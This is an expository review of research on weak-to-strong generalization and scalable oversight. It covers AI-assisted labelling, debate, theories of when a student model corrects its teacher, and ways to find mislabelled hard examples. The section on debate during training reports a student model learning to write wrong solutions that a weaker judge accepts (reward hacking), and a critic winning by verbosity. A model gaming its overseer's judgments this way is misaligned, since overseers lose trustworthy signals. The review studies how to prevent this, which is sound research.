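Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. Unaided people scored 28.4% on these and the AI scored 37.7%, so h − a in the formula was negative, and sending the questions to unaided people would have made the labels worse. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, which is ahead of the AI by less than one of the 122 questions in the test. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but only by 5.3 points on questions it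 got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The help had mostly led people to agree with the AI, which does little to correct its labels.

The other kind of help split each question into parts. The AI answered the parts it was sure of, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the answers. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages but did not help them detect deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the AI had divided up what a conversation was about instead of whether a speaker was being deceptive. Splitting a question helps only if the parts together tell labellers what they need to know. The size of each effect is uncertain because there were fewer than 200 questions across eight sources.

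### Debate narrows a question to one disputed claim

A labeller can sometimes check one step of an argument even if they can't follow the whole argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to find the step that matters.

1. Two AI agents see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other's.
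3. A person reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one agent makes a false claim, the other can win by pointing out where it is wrong. The person judging only has to hear the one line of argument that the agents consider decisive, rather than every argument on both sides.

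Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. In a small version, an agent called Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the second count. Alice divides it into two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the first of these. She then claims one prime from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12, and Bob again disputes the first, which leaves her claiming that 9 is prime. The judge notes that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses.

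Each exchange halves the disputed range, so settling a claim takes four exchanges for 16 numbers and about 30 for a billion. The judge only has to check that each pair of subtotals adds up to the disputed total and, at the end, test whether one number is prime, rather than count all the primes. If Alice's original total is right, she can give true subtotals throughout, and Bob has no false one to challenge.

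The same idea has a precise form in the theory of computation. Let H be a judge that can make only quick checks. Working alone, the judge answers a question q by computing H(q). If Alice may offer a statement x and Bob a reply y, she wins when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, when she has some statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating statements. If the number of turns may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an impossibly long time. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and people make mistakes even on simple steps.

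The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw six pixels of each picture, while both agents saw all of it. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not. Debate clearly helped, but the judge was limited more by missing information than by a lack of ability, and neither agent could lie about a pixel.

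Irving and colleagues had two main worries about human judges. A person who already believes something false may reject a correct argument against it. A debate may also end at a step the judge can't follow, for example when two agents dispute a line of a proof and the judge doesn't know what its terms mean.

### Using debate to produce weak labels

Debate can also improve a teacher before it labels anything. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, added a debate step to the standard experiment of Burns and colleagues. The teachers had 7 billion parameters (Qwen-7B), and the student had 14 billion (Qwen-14B).

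1. Two copies of the 14-billion-parameter model debate whether a proposed answer is correct. Chance decides which side each takes. One argues its case, the other replies and criticises it, and the first then rebuts the criticism.
2. A teacher reads each question together with its debate and trains on ground truth. Lang and colleagues repeat this with different debates to produce four teachers.
3. The four teachers label fresh questions, and the average of their predictions becomes the weak label.
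4. The student trains on these labels.

The teachers therefore learn from correct answers which arguments to rely on, and the student's own base model supplies the arguments. The table compares this method with ordinary weak labels on four datasets: science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) and preferences between assistants' replies (AnthropicHH). All figures are percentages.

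| Dataset | Teacher | Student, ordinary labels | Student, debate labels | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44.1 → 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51.3 → 69.2 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30.4 → 56.5 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35.0 → 70.0 |

The method also beat the auxiliary confidence loss, which recovered between 17.4% and 56.4% of the gap. But the teacher and ceiling were only two to four points apart, so these rises in PGR over ordinary labels amount to just 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy. The AnthropicHH result means very little because every model scored about as well as guessing.

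It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the debates. With a single teacher that read one debate per question, the student gained 0.2 points on three datasets and nothing on the fourth. Averaging four teachers that all read the same debates added at most another 0.2 points. Most of the improvement appeared only when the teachers read different debates. This suggests that the variety of arguments helped, but Lang and colleagues didn't test an average of four teachers that had read no debates.

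A single adviser gave worse results than debate on every dataset. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favoured debate, because the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy, apparently because the debaters lost track of the long transcripts.

### Why debate didn't help the fact-checkers

In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found no benefit from debate. Raters who saw one AI argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" were right 64.9% of the time on the 280 sentences, against 67.3% without help, a difference that wasn't significant. Debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI's own verdict was right. Raters may have ignored the arguments. They had twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

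This doesn't contradict the result from Lang and colleagues, because the two studies had very different designs and measured different outcomes. The fact-checkers were people who saw both arguments at once, with no replies, and had no correct answers to learn from. Lang and colleagues' teachers trained on up to 10,000 questions with debates and correct answers, and four of them voted. The fact-checking study measured how well judges labelled the cases on which the AI was least confident, while Lang and colleagues measured a student's accuracy on ordinary questions after training.

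Human judges can benefit from debate in other settings. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and found that debate improved their accuracy by 4–10% compared with advice from a single AI. Because advice from a single AI can lower accuracy, it is an easier baseline to beat than unaided raters.

A study of AI judges suggests what may have gone wrong with the fact-checkers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed answers to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies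 correct and incorrect answers.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the fact-checking debate fits the same pattern, since on the 280 sentences the AI that wrote the arguments was less accurate than the people judging them. The lack of replies is a less likely cause, because Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit.

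### Debate throughout training

A labeller's judgement has to stay reliable for longer when its verdicts are the reward in reinforcement learning, because the student keeps adapting to them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Unlike the teachers in Lang and colleagues' study, this judge was never trained on ground truth or the debates.

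When the judge saw only the solutions, the student's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as the student learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution first, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training without debate and training on the true answers. The baseline here is the student trained without debate, whereas the usual PGR starts from the teacher.

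The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when to stop training. But debate took more training steps to reach its peak, and it worked only with a limit on the length of the critic's statements. In early trials without that limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with the true answers, to test whether a better critic would help. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, and it recognised more mistakes than it could get the judge to accept.

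## When a strong model corrects its teacher and when it copies it

Expert labels on hard examples are worth their price only if the student would otherwise repeat its teacher's mistakes on them. Experiments so far have given mixed results. On language tasks, GPT-4 models recovered much of the gap between their weak teacher's performance and their own when trained on correct labels, but they recovered little of it in reward modelling. Since 2024, several groups of theorists have tried to prove under what conditions a student corrects its teacher.

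On a yes/no task, a student that disagrees with its teacher has either corrected a mistake or made a new one. Let α be the teacher's error rate, D the share of examples on which the two disagree, and K the share on which the student corrects the teacher. Then

student error = α + D − 2K

Suppose a teacher is wrong on 30% of examples and its student disagrees with it on 20%. If every disagreement is a correction, the student's error is 10%. If half are, its error is 30%, the same as the teacher's, and if none are, it is 50%. Without ground truth, a developer can measure how often the student disagrees with the teacher (D) but not how many of those disagreements are corrections (K), so most of the theory is about conditions that force K to be large.

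### Mistakes the student cannot express

The simplest result is for students that predict a number, such as the price of a house, with errors measured by their average square. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) studied this case in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They found that the student's gain goes with its misfit, which is how far its predictions remain from the teacher's labels after training, as Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, summarise the result. Write d(a, b) for the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

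d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20, because the full disagreement is subtracted from the teacher's error.

This assumes that the student can represent the truth, that training finds the closest fit to the teacher among the functions the student can represent, and that those functions form a convex set. In a convex set, any weighted average of two members is also a member.

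The proof is geometric. The student's possible functions form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The truth lies in this set, the teacher lies outside it, and training moves the student to the point in the set nearest to the teacher. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step towards the truth would stay inside the set and bring the student closer to the teacher. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which gives the inequality.

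When the student can only take weighted sums of fixed features, the inequality becomes an equality, and the teacher's error of 0.30 splits into two parts. The student exactly copies the 0.20 that it can express and drops the 0.10 that it can't. For example, a teacher might overvalue every house with a swimming pool and also add an amount that depends on the spelling of the street name. A student whose features include pools but not spelling will copy the pool mistake and drop the spelling mistake.

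A developer can measure the misfit without ground truth, which makes the formula attractive. But stopping training early to increase the misfit doesn't increase the guaranteed gain, because the student is then no longer the closest fit. A student flexible enough to reproduce the teacher exactly has no misfit and no guaranteed gain. The result is only a guide for large language models, because they are very flexible when training can change all their weights, and the functions they can represent don't form a convex set.

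### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies classification. It distinguishes pseudolabel correction, where the student is right on examples the teacher labelled wrongly, from coverage expansion, where the student is right on examples the teacher didn't label. (This is a different team from the Lang and colleagues who tested debate.)

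The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and not at all if the counts were equal. A student that only counts words can match this teacher perfectly by ignoring every other word. It then copies all the rule's mistakes, and on reviews with neither word it can only guess.

The rule labels "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive. To agree, a student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of a review's meaning would also have to call many similar reviews positive, and so get wrong some that the rule had correctly labelled negative.

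The proof makes this precise by giving each review a neighbourhood, which might be all its fluent paraphrases. The student has to be consistent, meaning that it gives most reviews the same answer as most of their neighbours. The mislabelled reviews also need enough correctly labelled neighbours, a condition that Lang and colleagues call expansion and measure with a number c. Within one true class, the condition covers every sufficiently large group of correctly labelled reviews that the student could get right. If such a group makes up a share u of all the correctly labelled reviews, its neighbours must include more than a share c × u of the mislabelled ones. With c = 0.8, a fully consistent student that is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews must also be right on at least 72% of the mislabelled ones.

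For a fully consistent student, the bound within one class is

student error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2)

The bound has an extra term if the student is inconsistent on some examples. It holds only if the teacher is right on more than half of the class and the student fits the teacher's labels reasonably well. When c is 0, the bound is D + α, which is the error of a student that corrects none of its teacher's mistakes. A perfect student disagrees with its teacher on exactly the share α, so its bound is α(2 − 3c/2), which is lower than the teacher's error only if c is above two thirds.

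Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, using a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to write the neighbours. The table covers the reviews that the rule labelled. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Teacher's error (%) | c | Disagreement (%) | Bound on student's error (%) | Student's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11 | 0.85 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
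| Positive | 33 | 0.50 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The bounds come from a tighter version of the formula. The simple version gives 9% for negative reviews and the same 37% for positive ones.

The student improved on its teacher for negative reviews but not for positive ones. By the formula at the start of this section, it corrected roughly 9 or 10 of the 11 percentage points of error on negative reviews. On positive reviews, it corrected about 13 or 14 of the 33 points but added about 15 or 16 points of new mistakes, so it disagreed with the teacher on 29% of these reviews without being more accurate. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference, and a developer who saw only the average might have bought no expert labels for the positive reviews.

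The match between bounds and results is encouraging, but it rests on one dataset and a very simple teacher. The values of c may also be too high, because Lang and colleagues used the lowest value from repeated training runs instead of finding the worst possible group of reviews, which would take too much computing.

### Examples the teacher left unlabelled

The same student misclassified at most 16% of the negative reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, and at most 29% of the positive ones. Both rates are much better than guessing, even though the student was trained without labels for reviews of this kind.

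Here the theorem requires the unlabelled examples to have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones. For a fully consistent student, and leaving aside a small allowance for groups too small to count, it gives

error on unlabelled examples ≤ (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

where D and α refer to the labelled examples. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of those and the student disagrees with it on 26%. The bound is 10% when c is 1, about 21% when c is 0.8, and 53% when c is 0.5, which is no better than guessing on a yes/no task.

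By this theorem, training only on easy examples and leaving the hard ones unlabelled is safe when the hard examples are similar to the easy ones, but the guarantee weakens quickly as they become less similar. A difference between the examples a model trains on and those it is used on is called distribution shift. A student trained on film reviews might do well on reviews of television series, which share most of their vocabulary of praise and complaint. It would have fewer neighbouring examples to rely on in reviews of kitchen knives, where "dull" and "sharp" describe the blade instead of the writing.

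### Examples that contain an easy and a hard pattern

Some examples contain both a clue that the teacher can use and one that only the student can use. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* that the student learns to use the second kind of clue mainly from these examples.

An online shop might want to know which of 1,000 reviewers are satisfied. Some reviews have only a star rating, some only text, and some both. The teacher can read stars but not text, so it has to guess on text-only reviews.

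| Reviews | Number | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars only (easy-only) | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Stars and text (overlapping) | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Text only (hard-only) | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The teacher labels the 300 overlapping reviews by their stars and gets 95% right. The student can read, so it learns from these reviews which wording goes with dissatisfaction. It can then apply this to reviews without stars, where the teacher was guessing. The 100 wrong labels on text-only reviews do little harm here because the guesses are unrelated to the wording.

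Shin and colleagues call the share of overlapping examples the overlap density, which is 30% here. The number of overlapping examples limits the student, so only 300 of the shop's 1,000 reviews are useful for teaching it to read complaints.

They adapted Lang and colleagues' theorem to this case. The teacher guesses on the text-only reviews, so α is 0.5, and any student will disagree with those guesses about half the time, so D is also 0.5. Suppose c, now measured between the overlapping reviews and the mislabelled text-only ones, is 0.8. If a fully consistent student agrees with the teacher on 95% of the correctly labelled overlapping reviews, it must correct at least 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, of the teacher's mistakes on text-only reviews. Its error on text-only reviews is then at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.76, or 24%.

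In a simulation, Shin and colleagues gradually raised the overlap density. With very few overlapping examples, the student struggled with the hard pattern and could even do worse on the easy one. As the density increased, its accuracy rose steeply and eventually approached that of a student trained on correct labels. On real datasets, they report that gains also followed overlap density, though they had to estimate which examples overlapped.

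If this account is right, the student may learn most from overlapping examples, which contain both the easy pattern and the hard one. It learns nothing about text from a review with only stars, and the teacher's label for a review with only text is no better than a coin toss. This gives developers who train only on easy examples another reason to include the hardest ones that the teacher can still label correctly. Where overlapping examples are plentiful, there would also be less need for expert labels, because the student can learn the hard pattern without expert labels. However, developers may not be able to find the overlapping examples without the true answers.

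### When more training undoes the correction

The two theorems on neighbours describe a student that has finished training, but they don't show that training will produce such a student. Oh and colleagues (not the team that compared random selection with uncertainty) followed a small neural network through training on artificial data. Each example contained easy signals, hard signals or both, along with random noise. The student started from random weights, with no pretraining.

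In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 40% of examples were easy-only, 30% were hard-only and 30% contained both signals. The teacher reached 85.1% accuracy, about the best it could do, because it was bound to get half of the hard-only examples wrong. The researchers then trained students on different numbers of the teacher's labels.

- With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them but did no better than the teacher on new examples. It had memorised the noise.
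- With 2,000 labels, the student finished well ahead of the teacher.
- With 20,000 labels, the student was almost perfect early in training and then got worse as training continued.

The last result is the most troubling, because a developer would expect more labels to help. Oh and colleagues suggest an explanation but did not prove it. With the usual loss, each label pulls the student towards it with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the student already gives that label. In the shop example, a student that has learned to read complaints might give the true answer 99% probability every time. Of the 500 reviews with text, 385 have right labels, and each pulls with a strength of 0.01, for a total of about 4. The 115 wrong labels each pull with a strength of 0.99, for a total of about 114. Further training therefore mostly teaches the student to fit the mistakes, and the student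 can lose the hard pattern as a result.

In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline within the first pass through the data. In tests by Oh and colleagues, students also lost most or all of their gains over the teacher if training went on long enough. So whether a student corrects its teacher can depend on when training stops, as well as on the examples and the models.

The same pattern appeared less clearly in a test on real images. Oh and colleagues paired handwritten digits, dimmed some almost to black, and had the models classify the digits as odd or even. The student did 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so this is weak support for the pattern.

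### Mistakes that form a pattern

The shop's student benefited from a teacher that guessed when a review had no stars. A real labeller may have a habit instead. If the teacher marks all 200 reviews without stars as "satisfied", and half of those reviewers are unhappy, 100 labels are still wrong. But the student can now fit all 200 labels with one simple rule, that a missing rating means a satisfied customer.

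Mistakes like these are systematic, and all the results so far offer less protection against them than against scattered mistakes. A strong student can fit them easily, so it has little misfit. The nearest neighbours of the mislabelled examples are also mislabelled, so expansion is low. Expert labels are most valuable here, because a few dozen correctly labelled reviews without stars would contradict the rule.

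Correct labels can also mislead a student when the training data contains a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in that data but not in general. Suppose most of the shop's unhappy reviewers last year were in Portugal, where a courier kept breaking parcels. The teacher judges these reviews by their stars and labels them correctly, but the student may still learn to treat Portuguese place names as a sign of dissatisfaction, in the same way that it learned to recognise complaints. The overlap argument gives no reason to expect the student to prefer the useful pattern to the accidental one.

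More accurate labels on the same reviews would not help, since the labels were already right. The student needs reviews that separate the two patterns, such as reviews from happy customers in Lisbon.

### A bias that more labels do not remove

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (August 2025), Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues showed that some teacher errors can persist even with unlimited data. They compared ordinary training on weak labels with label refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the teacher's answers in its prompt and writes its own answers to use as training labels.

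They assume that a language model answers each question in one of several hidden modes, which they call concepts. A concept could be a persona, such as a plain-spoken adviser or a flowery one. The untrained strong model answers well in every persona but uses them in the wrong proportions. The teacher uses the right persona but answers less well. The aim is to combine the teacher's choice of persona with the strong model's quality.

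Under these assumptions, neither method reaches the target, however many labels the developer collects. Ordinary training passes the teacher's flaws on to the student. Refinement avoids most of that, but the strong model has to infer the persona from the teacher's flawed answers, which usually leave some uncertainty. If it gives the plain-spoken adviser a probability of 90%, about a tenth of the refined labels will be florid. Even with a million of these labels, the student will learn to be florid about a tenth of the time. The remaining error is small when the personas are easy to tell apart, and large when the teacher's flaws make its answers resemble the wrong persona's.

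Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised method that does converge on the target. It uses the weak labels only to estimate how often each concept should occur, and takes the answers from the strong model. Feng and colleagues' method of passing on what a teacher learned, instead of its answers, follows a similar logic.

In a small test, Somerstep and colleagues used four weaker models to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona. Ordinary training on weak labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. For the idealised method, they sampled answers from the strong model, sorted them into clusters, and fine-tuned the model on the cluster closest to the teacher's answers. This transferred the persona without reducing accuracy. But personas are unusually easy to sort, and they accept that the method may not be practical for tasks such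 as mathematical reasoning.

This proof is consistent with the more hopeful theorems. It shows that a student will not match the ideal model exactly, but such a student can still be far better than its teacher. Lang and colleagues also start from a different assumption, that students cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without getting other labels wrong, while the students in the 2025 proof can learn those mistakes. Which assumption is more accurate probably varies by task, and a developer would need some ground truth to find out.

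### What pretraining has to supply

Much of this theory assumes that the student already represents its inputs usefully. Two papers from May 2026 examine where that ability comes from. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat the skill a student must learn as a single direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts in a random direction has almost no overlap with the right one; in 10,000 dimensions, the typical correlation is about 0.01. Yao and colleagues show that when the skill is difficult and the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, such a student learns almost nothing, even from ground-truth labels.

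Pretraining helps by starting the student close enough to the right direction for the weak labels to pull it the rest of the way. The labels cannot take it all the way, however. After long training, the guaranteed limit on the student's squared distance from the truth settles at

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here δ is the size of the training steps, G the noise in individual updates, μ the strength of the pull towards the truth, and φ the teacher's systematic bias. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but only a less biased teacher reduces the second. Halving the bias cuts that second term to a quarter. This is another reason to spend money on improving the labeller's judgement rather than on collecting more labels from it.

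Yao and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using as students 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved throughout pretraining. The teachers, models with about 1 billion parameters, supplied weak labels for how helpful or harmless replies were. Students from early in pretraining, including about the first 15 copies of Pythia, failed to beat their teachers. Later ones did, and then the gains levelled off. The best predictor of success was how accurately a linear probe could read the right answer from the student before it was trained on weak labels. For Pythia on harmlessness, the probe's accuracy explained about 90% of the variation between copies.

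The experiment may somewhat overstate the importance of pretraining, because Yao and colleagues kept each student's weights fixed and trained only a linear layer on top. The student could therefore use only information that pretraining had already made easy to extract. Oh and colleagues' student had no pretraining and still outperformed its teacher, although on artificial data with many overlapping examples.

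Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the student's internal features change. In their theory, pretraining has narrowed the search to a small set of directions, and the weak labels pick out the right one. In a simulation where pretraining had cut the search from 1,024 dimensions to 128, the relevant parts of the student reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the right direction in 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels had not reached that correlation after 20 million steps, but it used examples drawn from all 1,024 dimensions, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of narrowing the search than for the quality of weak labels.

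In Awano and Suzuki's result, the student outperforms its teacher because it learns the teacher's skill while keeping other skills that the teacher never had. The proof requires the teacher to be close to the right direction already, and it does not show that the student gets any closer. The result therefore explains how weak labels can bring out what a student knows, but not how a student corrects its teacher's mistakes on hard examples.

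If weak labels mostly bring out what pretraining supplied, the successful experiments may be weak evidence about skills that no person has. Neither 2026 paper draws this conclusion, but it follows from their reasoning, and it strengthens the worry that Burns and colleagues raised about exposure to human answers. On a task beyond human ability, a student might start far from the right direction, as the early Pythia checkpoints did. Measuring that distance with a probe would require reliable labels for the same task.

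Overlapping examples may offer a way around this. A radiologist can label a scan that shows a large tumour, and the same scan may contain faint tissue changes that no radiologist has learned to see. A student model could learn to recognise those changes from correctly labelled scans, even if its pretraining text contained no description of them. It could then find tumours that its teachers would miss, if the faint changes also appear before a tumour is large enough to see.

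## Can hard examples be found without the true answers?

A developer has to find overlapping examples before training on them, and hard ones before sending them to an expert. Without the true answers, the developer can suspect that a label is wrong when the teacher is unsure of it, the student disagrees with it, labellers disagree about it, or similar examples have a different label.

Suppose an archive wants to sort 1,000 undated letters into those written before 1900 and those written later. A volunteer labels them, and many of her mistakes can be detected because she hesitates, perhaps over a faded letter, or because a language model trained on many old letters gives a different label. But suppose all the volunteers believe that nobody typed letters before 1900. They will label a typed letter from 1893 "after 1900" without hesitating, and the letters most like it will also be typed and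 have the same label. If the language model has learned the same false rule, none of the four signs will reveal the mistake.

### How sure the teacher is

Developers can measure a teacher's confidence by the probability it gives to its answer or, as in the fact-checking study, by the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer. Repeated attempts measure the teacher's consistency, not its accuracy. For example, the volunteer would give the typed letter the same wrong date every time. Routing by AI confidence has the same weakness.

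Filtering labels by confidence can cause problems even when confidence is a good guide to accuracy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a teacher is mostly unsure about hard questions, so discarding doubtful labels leaves an easy training set. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct taught the much larger Llama 3 70B to solve problems from the MATH dataset. The teacher attempted each problem ten times, and Shi and colleagues kept only the problems on which a set share of the attempts agreed.

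| Agreement required | Student's accuracy on 500 problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.2 |
| 50% | 30.0 |
| 70% | 34.4 |
| 90% | 32.6 |
| 100% | 22.6 |

A stricter filter always left a higher share of correct labels, but the student got worse once more than 70% of the ten attempts had to agree. When all ten had to agree, the student scored below its teacher's 23.8%. At that setting, the average difficulty of the training problems had fallen from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's five-level scale, and counting and probability had shrunk from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%. The strictest filter also leaves the fewest problems to train on, which may explain part of the drop in the student's score.

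### Getting the hard questions back

Shi and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the student to label the questions its teacher was unsure of.

1. The teacher answers every question ten times, with its reasoning written out. The developer keeps the questions on which enough attempts agree.
2. The student trains on those questions and the teacher's answers.
3. The trained student answers the discarded questions several times each. The developer keeps the ones on which the student's own attempts agree.
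4. A fresh copy of the strong model trains on both sets together.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for two pairs of models. The DeepSeek teacher had 7 billion parameters and its student 67 billion. The fourth and fifth columns show the best result across several thresholds.

| Models and test | Teacher | All weak labels | After step 2 | After step 4 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
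| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

In three of the four rows, the student scored above the ceiling, so its PGR was more than 1. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions evidently didn't bring out everything these models could do.

Most of the improvement came from the first filter. Recovering the hard questions added 0.6 to 1.8 points. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, it raised accuracy at all 16 threshold combinations that Shi and colleagues report. On MATH, it did so at only 4 of 15, and the largest gain was five problems out of 500. The DeepSeek result is firmer, because a second test on 5,000 MATH problems showed a gain at nine of ten combinations.

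The second filter is necessary. When Shi and colleagues added all the student's answers to the GSM8K training set without checking them for agreement, accuracy fell in three of four settings and stayed the same in the fourth. But the filter can't catch a mistake that the student makes every time.

A developer would also struggle to choose the thresholds. On MATH, the best first threshold was 70% for Llama 3 and 30% for DeepSeek. At 70%, the DeepSeek student scored 16.4%, slightly less than with no filter. Nothing in the weak labels shows which setting is right, and Shi and colleagues leave automatic selection as an open problem, so the method still needs some true answers to set the thresholds. The gains were also smaller outside mathematics. On the science questions of SciQ, a 14-billion-parameter student went from 88.6% to 89.7%, and on a test of recognising paraphrases it gained about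 a third of a point.

### When the student disagrees with its teacher

The developer can also train the student on the weak labels and find those to which it still gives a low probability. These labels have the highest cross-entropy loss, and the "small-loss trick" drops them. If the developer knows that a fifth of the labels are wrong, they drop the fifth with the highest loss.

The error rate usually comes from experts who relabel a sample. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, report that earlier methods of estimating it were far off in weak-to-strong experiments because they assume that models or examples are independent of each other. A high loss shows that the student or the teacher is wrong, but not which. This signal also fades with training, because a student that has learned its teacher's mistakes no longer disagrees with them.

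Co-supervised learning replaces the single cutoff with two checks for agreement, and the single teacher with a group of specialists. In one experiment, the teachers used AlexNet and the student used DINOv2, a much stronger image model. A generalist teacher covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The levels below it had two specialists with 500 classes each, then four with 250, then eight with 125.

1. The student trains on the generalist's labels.
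2. For each image, the program picks the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current one.
3. A specialist student learns from each specialist teacher. The program then tests every label in two ways. Teacher–student consistency requires the specialist student to agree roughly with its teacher. Local–global consistency requires the general student to agree roughly with the specialist student.
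4. The general student trains on the labels that pass, and the program moves on to the next, narrower group of specialists.

If one specialist covers dogs, a student that recognises a dog in a photograph but can't name the breed can still choose the right specialist to learn it from. The agreement checks are lenient for a similar reason. Liu and Alahi compared the models' top three classes instead of requiring the same first choice, so each round removes only the most suspicious labels.

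If the program had always picked the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists would have raised label accuracy by more than five percentage points. Letting the student choose achieved about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists and both checks, the student beat one trained by the generalist by more than 15% in PGR. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles of image, the improvement was 14% to 17%. The checks helped in every setting that Liu and Alahi tried, but part of the gain came from the specialists' extra knowledge.

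Liu and Alahi tested the method only on images. The method also compares models that have learned from one another, so a mistake the student has already copied can pass both checks.

### Labels that differ from their neighbours

A pretrained model turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar examples similar lists. To check a label, the developer finds the nearest examples in the student's embeddings and scores the label by the fraction that share it. If only two of a letter's ten nearest neighbours share its label, the score is 0.2 and the label is suspect. This applies the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which a student corrects a mislabelled example if enough of its neighbours have the right label.

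Typed letters from the 1890s would also pass this test. The opposite error can occur when an unusual letter has no close neighbours, because its correct label may look wrong beside the labels of dissimilar letters. The scores mean little if the student's embeddings group letters by subject instead of period.

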